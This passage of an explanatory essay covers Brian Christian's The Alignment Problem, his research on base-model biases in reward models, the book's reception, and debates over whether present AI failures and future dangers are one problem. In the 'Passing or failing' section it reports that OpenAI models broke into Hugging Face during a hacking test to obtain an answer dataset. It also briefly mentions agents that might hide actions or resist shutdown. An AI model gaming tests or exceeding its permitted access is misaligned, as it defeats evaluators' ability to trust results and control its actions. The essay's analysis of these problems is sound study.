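On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, as it should if the models really value these things differently. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.40–0.43, so the averages differed by about two fifths of a standard deviation. If the rankings followed a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

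That is a clear tendency, but the two families still have a lot in common. Both had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The models also differed on a second word list, which covered moral concerns such as care and authority, but these differences are harder to interpret. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did, both as the greatest thing and as the worst. That looks more like a general tendency to use such words than approval of authority.

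To find where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues examined the earlier stages of training. A developer first pretrains a language model on a huge body of text and then tunes it to follow instructions, and the reward models in the study were built on the tuned versions. A small Llama and a small Gemma showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words, both right after pretraining and after instruction tuning.

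### How a base model and a reward combine

In RLHF, developers usually penalise a chatbot for drifting too far from its base model, partly so that it keeps writing fluently. With this penalty, the best possible chatbot gives each answer y to a request x the probability

π_new(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

π_base is the base model's probability for the answer and r is its reward. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how much the reward counts against the penalty.

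Suppose a base model answers "Love" 80% of the time and "Freedom" 20%, and the reward model scores "Freedom" one point higher. With β = 1, the weights are 0.8 for "Love" and 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 for "Freedom", so the chatbot will still answer "Love" about 60% of the time, despite its lower score. With β = 2, it will answer "Freedom" about 65% of the time. If the base model gave both answers equally often, β = 1 would result in "Freedom" 73% of the time, the same percentage as under the rule for human choices.

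The base model therefore influences the result in two ways when developers build the reward model from the same family. It supplies the starting probabilities and shapes the reward. Loosening the penalty reduces only the first influence.

The formula also works backwards. Given two language models, one can calculate the reward that would turn the first into the second. Up to a constant, it is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This is inverse reinforcement learning with a language model in place of the human driver. But the log-ratio exaggerates differences in the probabilities of tokens that neither model is likely to use. A token that rises from one in a billion to one in a million gets a log-ratio of 6.9, while a word that rises from 10% to 60% gets only 1.8. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities,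 which makes the rare token's score negligible.

With this correction, the reward that would turn a small Gemma into a small Llama ranks "Freedom" first and "Love" second from last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that the researchers compared, and the gap generally grew with model size. Larger models in these two families don't seem to be converging on the same values.

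### How much human feedback does it take?

Christian and colleagues tested whether enough human comparisons could remove a bias that a reward model starts with. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same data and settings for both. They used two separate collections of comparisons and saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps.

With about 77,000 comparisons from the first collection, called Skywork, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and the remaining gap did not close.

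| Reward models compared | Comparisons used | Gap in agency and communion at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma, Skywork data | 77,000 | Narrower, but still there |
| Llama and Gemma, Unified Feedback data | 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 | Smaller with more data; about 100,000 needed to mitigate it |
| Qwen against Llama or Gemma | 100,000 | Still there |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by Yang and colleagues | More than 630,000 | Still large |

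The number of comparisons mattered, but their source made little difference. The last row isn't a fair comparison with the others, although it looks like the strongest evidence that the bias persists. Yang and colleagues trained their models with an extra term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, and this may preserve its preferences too. The original "Love" and "Freedom" models were trained this way, so they may show a sharper contrast than ordinary reward models would. The Qwen result, from an exploratory test with models by the Chinese company Alibaba, is better evidence that 100,000 comparisons are not always enough.

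Christian and colleagues conclude that "reward models are not a blank slate", and that developers who choose a base model are choosing values as well as performance. The retraining experiments support this well, since only the base model differed between the paired runs. The experiments don't show which values are better, or what in pretraining caused the difference.

It is less certain how much this matters for chatbots. The evidence comes almost entirely from one-word answers, and people rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever. In the 2025 study, the researchers found similar patterns when they searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, which strengthens the evidence somewhat. But they inferred the effect on chatbots from the highest-scoring words, rather than training chatbots on the different reward models and comparing their behavior.

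They also studied mainly two families of models, both from 2024, because they needed models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, were public. In 2025, they noted that no major laboratory had released a reward model of its own. Outsiders can't check whether the leading companies use far more comparisons or correct for such biases in other ways.

### Passing or failing

More recently, Christian has turned from learned rewards to the scores that developers use in tests. Fortune (2026) reported that during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, the company's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosted a dataset of the answers. Christian lists an article on the incident among his publications, and it names a "binary performance metric" as an unexamined cause.

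A binary metric records only success or failure, so a model that almost solves a task gets the same zero as one that does nothing. In the backflip experiment, by contrast, a wriggle could win its comparison by being slightly better than another. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, probably only 60–70% of the tasks in this test were possible, since some of the software flaws may let an attacker crash a program but not take it over. On the impossible tasks, honest work always scores zero, so a model can gain points only by cheating. Giving credit for partial progress, or for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, would weaken that incentive. Such credit would need careful design, because the bicycle's bonus was also a form of partial credit.

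## How the book was received

Reviewers in newspapers and trade magazines liked the book, mostly because Christian explains a technical subject clearly. Kirkus Reviews (2020) called it "technically rich but accessible", and Publishers Weekly (2020) found it refreshing that he describes so many failures without concluding that things will end badly. In the *Wall Street Journal*, David Shaywitz (2020) stressed how often algorithms struggle with real-world problems. On the book's official page, Christian quotes the Journal's description of it as "nuanced and captivating".

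He also quotes *Nature* there as calling the book "meticulously researched and superbly written". The scholar Kate Crawford uses the same words on her website for her own book, *Atlas of AI*. Virginia Dignum reviewed the two books together in 2021, so she probably meant the praise for both.

Ezra Klein, in The New York Times' *If ‘All Models Are Wrong’* (2021), called *The Alignment Problem* the best book he had read on the main technical and moral questions of AI. Polhemus notes in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning* (2020, since updated) that in 2024 the newspaper named it one of the five best books about AI and recommended it to anyone planning to read only one. The book was a finalist for the *Los Angeles Times* science and technology prize, and Christian won a 2022 science communication award from the US National Academies.

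General reviewers wrote more about today's biased systems than about reward learning. The Kirkus review opens with a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it. The program has learned a stereotype from its text, so subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "doctor" and adding those for "woman" gives a result closest to "nurse". The review misstates this calculation. It also mentions inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), from the later chapters, and Christian's warning that IRL is "easier said than done".

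### What specialists thought

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who ran a newsletter about the field, really enjoyed the book. He already knew most of its ideas, but not how people had come to them, and he compared the book to a well-organised literature survey that is also fun to read.

Shah thought the chapter on shaping was especially useful among those on reward, because it shows that choosing a reward is only part of the job. The psychologist B. F. Skinner once tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by waiting to reward its first swipe at the ball, but the pigeon never swiped. His team then rewarded anything slightly like a swipe, even a look at the ball, and within minutes the bird was knocking the ball around the box.

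Shah added that Christian doesn't always say how such stories bear on alignment. His example was a simulation by Dave Ackley and Michael Littman, in which creatures inherited a reward function, with random mutations, and learned over their lives to maximise it. Creatures that liked trees survived more often, since trees hid them from predators. But as they aged they became so good at staying near trees that they never left, and they starved. Evolution didn't correct this because they had already reproduced. The reward function worked only as long as a creature wasn't too good at maximising it. Shah saw this as a small case of what researchers call the inner alignment problem, in which a training process produces a system whose goals differ from what the process selected for.

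He thought the last part of the book, which includes inverse reinforcement learning and learning from comparisons, went much deeper into alignment than the rest. But he listed its methods without judging how well they work.

A pseudonymous reviewer, lsusr, who works in machine learning, called the book fantastic, though he warned that it might be obsolete in a decade or two. He had wanted to dislike it because he was tired of arguments about superintelligence that nobody could test, and he searched it for mistakes. He thought he had found one in the chapter on shaping, where Christian discusses rewards and punishments without mentioning that people also lead by example, but two chapters later he found a whole chapter on imitation. He said little about inverse reinforcement learning, but he did say that building a machine that embodies human preferences is only just possible, since those preferences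 are vague, change over time and contradict each other.

His warning about the book's age was reasonable. Christian sent the manuscript to his editor in October 2019, and by 2021 he was telling Wiblin and Harris that if he rewrote the book, he would write more about Transformers, the kind of network behind modern chatbots. The book mostly describes earlier programs that represented words as numbers.

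Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book on his blog, Bayesian Investor, was sceptical at first for a different reason. He thought most writers who concentrate on present-day AI miss how catastrophic a much more intelligent system could be. Christian won him over by presenting today's mistakes in a way that makes readers wonder what larger problems they might point to. McCluskey also said the book explained how to remove gender bias from the numbers that represent words in enough detail that he could mostly have programmed it himself. One odd result of the fix is that the corrected program rates "grandmothered in" and "grandfathered in" as equally natural.

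He had two complaints about the material on learning and preferences:

- Christian recommends a good curriculum, meaning that a system should start with easy material. McCluskey suspects this mostly makes up for weak systems and will matter less as computing power grows. He accepts that the *goals* in a curriculum matter, but a program that plays against itself gets harder opponents automatically, without a wise teacher.
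- Christian wants people to be able to see and correct the model that a platform has built of their preferences. McCluskey would like Facebook to stop showing him food made with eggs that aren't labelled pasture-raised, but he thinks a model good enough to know this would be too complicated for him to edit. A rule requiring editable models might therefore force platforms to use cruder ones.

The second complaint is more serious because Christian proposed inspection as the remedy for systems that treat a compulsion as a wish. McCluskey grants that a narrower rule could help someone who is trying to avoid alcohol.

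McCluskey also found it hard to tell how dangerous Christian thinks AI will be. Christian left this unclear deliberately, telling Wiblin and Harris that he had avoided debate as much as he could and hoped to persuade readers "by osmosis". He was more open in the interview, saying that he was more hopeful than not, expected AI to advance gradually, and worried less for now about machines that deliberately deceive people than about machines that will say anything that works.

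### Readers in other fields

Christian told Wiblin and Harris that computer scientists were among his keenest readers, and that data scientists at ordinary companies were also interested in the book. Doctors and lawyers also found uses for it. Isaac Kohane, who heads biomedical informatics at Harvard's medical school, recommended it on the university's news site.

Declan Grabb (2024) reviewed the book for forensic psychiatrists, who advise courts and often judge whether someone is dangerous. He expects AI models to recommend medication and perhaps involuntary hospitalization to prevent a suicide. His colleagues will then have to decide how much of a model's reasoning they need to see before they trust it, and what should happen when its advice does harm. He concluded from Christian's history of parole prediction that replacing a person's judgment with a formula doesn't remove bias.

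In the Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (2025), the army lawyer Benjamin Zeskind applies the book to autonomous weapons, which Christian barely mentions. He relies on the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's remark, quoted in the book, that a trained model predicts the future on the assumption that it will look like the past. Zeskind argues that wars differ so much that the data will nearly always be out of date. The law of armed conflict also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Two attacks that look identical from the air can differ in whether they pass this test because of peace talks or a commander's latest email.

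Zeskind's legal argument is stronger than his technical one. He says that weapons trained by trial and error would have to fail many times, and that in air strikes those failures would kill people. But engineers can do much of that training in simulation, as they did in the bicycle and driving experiments, though a simulation might leave out exactly the context he describes.

### Are today's failures and tomorrow's dangers one problem?

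Christian's most disputed idea is that today's biased or opaque systems and the long-term dangers of AI are part of a single problem. The people he talked to while researching the book also disagreed about it.

His best example comes from the 1990s, when researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk and could safely go home. One of them, Richard Ambrosino, noticed that his model had learned a strange rule: patients with a history of asthma were low-risk. Doctors told him the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that they sent those with it straight to hospital, often into intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive.

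Suppose 10% of ordinary pneumonia patients die. Asthma patients would die 20% of the time at home, but only 5% of the time in intensive care. The records show only the 5% rate, so a model trained on them ranks asthma patients among the safest. The prediction is accurate as long as nobody acts on it, but if the hospital sends these patients home, their death rate rises to 20%.

Ambrosino could see the rule because his model was a list of rules. His colleague Rich Caruana had trained a neural network on the same data and realised that it must have learned the same rule in a form nobody could read. They didn't use the network. Twenty years later, with better tools for inspecting models, Caruana found that the data also made chest pain, heart disease and being over 100 look protective.

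The example supports Christian in several ways. The model was good at predicting deaths in the records, as its makers had asked, but this was a faulty stand-in for what they wanted to know. Better accuracy would not have helped, since a stronger model would learn the pattern more reliably. The patients were saved because someone could inspect the model. Dario Amodei thought the two sets of problems were closely related even at a technical level, and his *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned abstract worries about future AI into tasks that machine-learning researchers could start on immediately.

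But some disputes about fairness are different. COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, led to a mathematical result that a small example can show. In two groups of 100 defendants, 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. A program flags 80% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
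|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Won't reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of these flagged wrongly | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally accurate in both groups, which seems fair, but a person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group. No adjustment can equalise all three percentages unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program makes no mistakes. The recorded rates may also be unfair if the police arrest one group more readily. Even if the program did exactly what its designers asked, people would still disagree about what to ask for.

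Robert Wiblin raised a similar difficulty with Christian's claim that climate change is an alignment problem because economies maximise profit and output while leaving out things like the sea level. Wiblin replied that people have known about this mismatch for years, and that it continues because some groups benefit from it and the others can't coordinate. Christian thought this "totally fair". He had planned a tenth chapter on combining the wishes of people who want different things, but left it out because the book was already about 18 months late. Its absence weakens the case that fairness and advanced AI pose one problem, since fairness disputes are so often about whose interests count. But advanced AI raises the same question, and by 2024 Christian was telling Hamilton that it was inseparable from the technical work.

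The other main reason for doubt is that future systems may be harder to control. The pneumonia model had no goals and could not resist correction, but a very capable agent might hide what it was doing or keep people from switching it off. Experience with parole scores is little help in preventing that. Taggart Tufte, who counts the book among the five best he has read, thinks Christian doesn't fully deal with this. Nobody knows whether a machine more intelligent than its makers would be more willing to defer to them, and Christian leaves the question open.

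How much this matters depends on how AI develops. Christian expected advanced AI to come from familiar methods, gradually enough for people to learn from each failure. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small safety organisation, expected a sudden jump in ability and thought that current methods could not be made safe. If they are right, fixing today's failures does little to prepare people for later ones. Christian didn't share their view, but he thought the stakes were high enough to want several hundred people working on it rather than 20 or 30. In 2024 he told Hamilton that the methods used to align chatbots had worked better than he would have imagined, though nobody knew whether they would work on more capable models.

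People who work on present harms have another reason to be wary of the merger. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that his opening chapters were partly an "on-ramp", using jail sentences and missed cancers to prepare readers for worries about much more powerful AI. Someone who cares about wrongful jailing for its own sake might not want it to serve as an introduction to something else. Still, Christian gives the subject a third of the book, and Cathy O'Neil, who had written a book about such harms, praised his account of the fairness researchers and the limits of their work.

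The vocabulary of alignment has spread. Nyrup (2026), in *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, calls value alignment an influential concept across AI ethics. This shows that the two communities now share a term, but not that they are working on the same problem. Christian seems right that a faulty stand-in for the intended goal is a common cause of failure, and that it is valuable to be able to inspect a system. His thesis is weaker where people disagree about the goal or where the system itself might resist correction.

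### Did his ties to CHAI tilt the book?

Christian was already discussing climate change as an alignment problem with Stuart Russell in 2014, two years before CHAI opened. Tom Griffiths, one of the book's subjects, is Christian's former co-author. Even the specialist praise is less independent than it looks, because Shah had been a doctoral student at CHAI. He knew many of the sixteen CHAI researchers whom the center lists as appearing in the book, though he isn't one of them.

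On the other hand, Christian interviewed about a hundred people, so those sixteen would be about one in six even if he interviewed them all. He also covers competing work. One topic of the last chapter is how to stop a machine from causing side effects, and most of the approaches come from elsewhere:

- Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested listing millions of facts about the world and penalising the machine for changing any it hadn't been asked to change.
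- Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built small test worlds. In one, an agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck there for good. With a suitable penalty, the agent puts a box there only if it has no other way to finish.
- Alex Turner, whom CHAI does list, picks a few goals at random and checks whether the machine could still achieve them after an action. In small test worlds this protects vases and cats surprisingly well, though nobody has told the machine about either.

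Researchers joke about a machine that cures a patient's cancer and then kills the patient to leave the world as it would have been if it had not acted. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that it was far from obvious how to make any of this work outside toy worlds.

Wiblin asked Christian whose overall view was closest to his own, and Christian named Amodei, who was never at CHAI. Christian also expected advanced AI to combine language models with reinforcement learning that plans ahead, whereas Wiblin described Russell as wanting to give up reinforcement learning in sufficiently advanced systems.

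The book leans towards people who think the problem is real and that research can solve it. Christian was not very interested in interviewing those who thought human-level AI was impossible or a century away, and he reasoned that people who weren't worried wouldn't read the book. Speaking off the record, some researchers told him they didn't expect the work to succeed. The book's bias is towards the field as a whole more than towards one center, and this probably matters more than favoring one center would, because readers hear less from the people most likely to challenge the premise.

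Russell argues for CHAI's programme in his own book, *Human Compatible* (2019). He says AI research has gone wrong by building machines to pursue fixed goals, and he proposes three principles that amount to the robot's side of an assistance game. Christian explains the same ideas, but presents them as one approach among several.

Russell also got harsher reviews. In *Nature*, the ethicist David Leslie was not convinced that a second intelligent species would ever arrive, and in the *New York Times*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would have the common sense not to destroy humanity while carrying out an order. Both objections also apply to much of what the researchers in Christian's book fear. Christian met less resistance partly because he told their stories without arguing their case himself.
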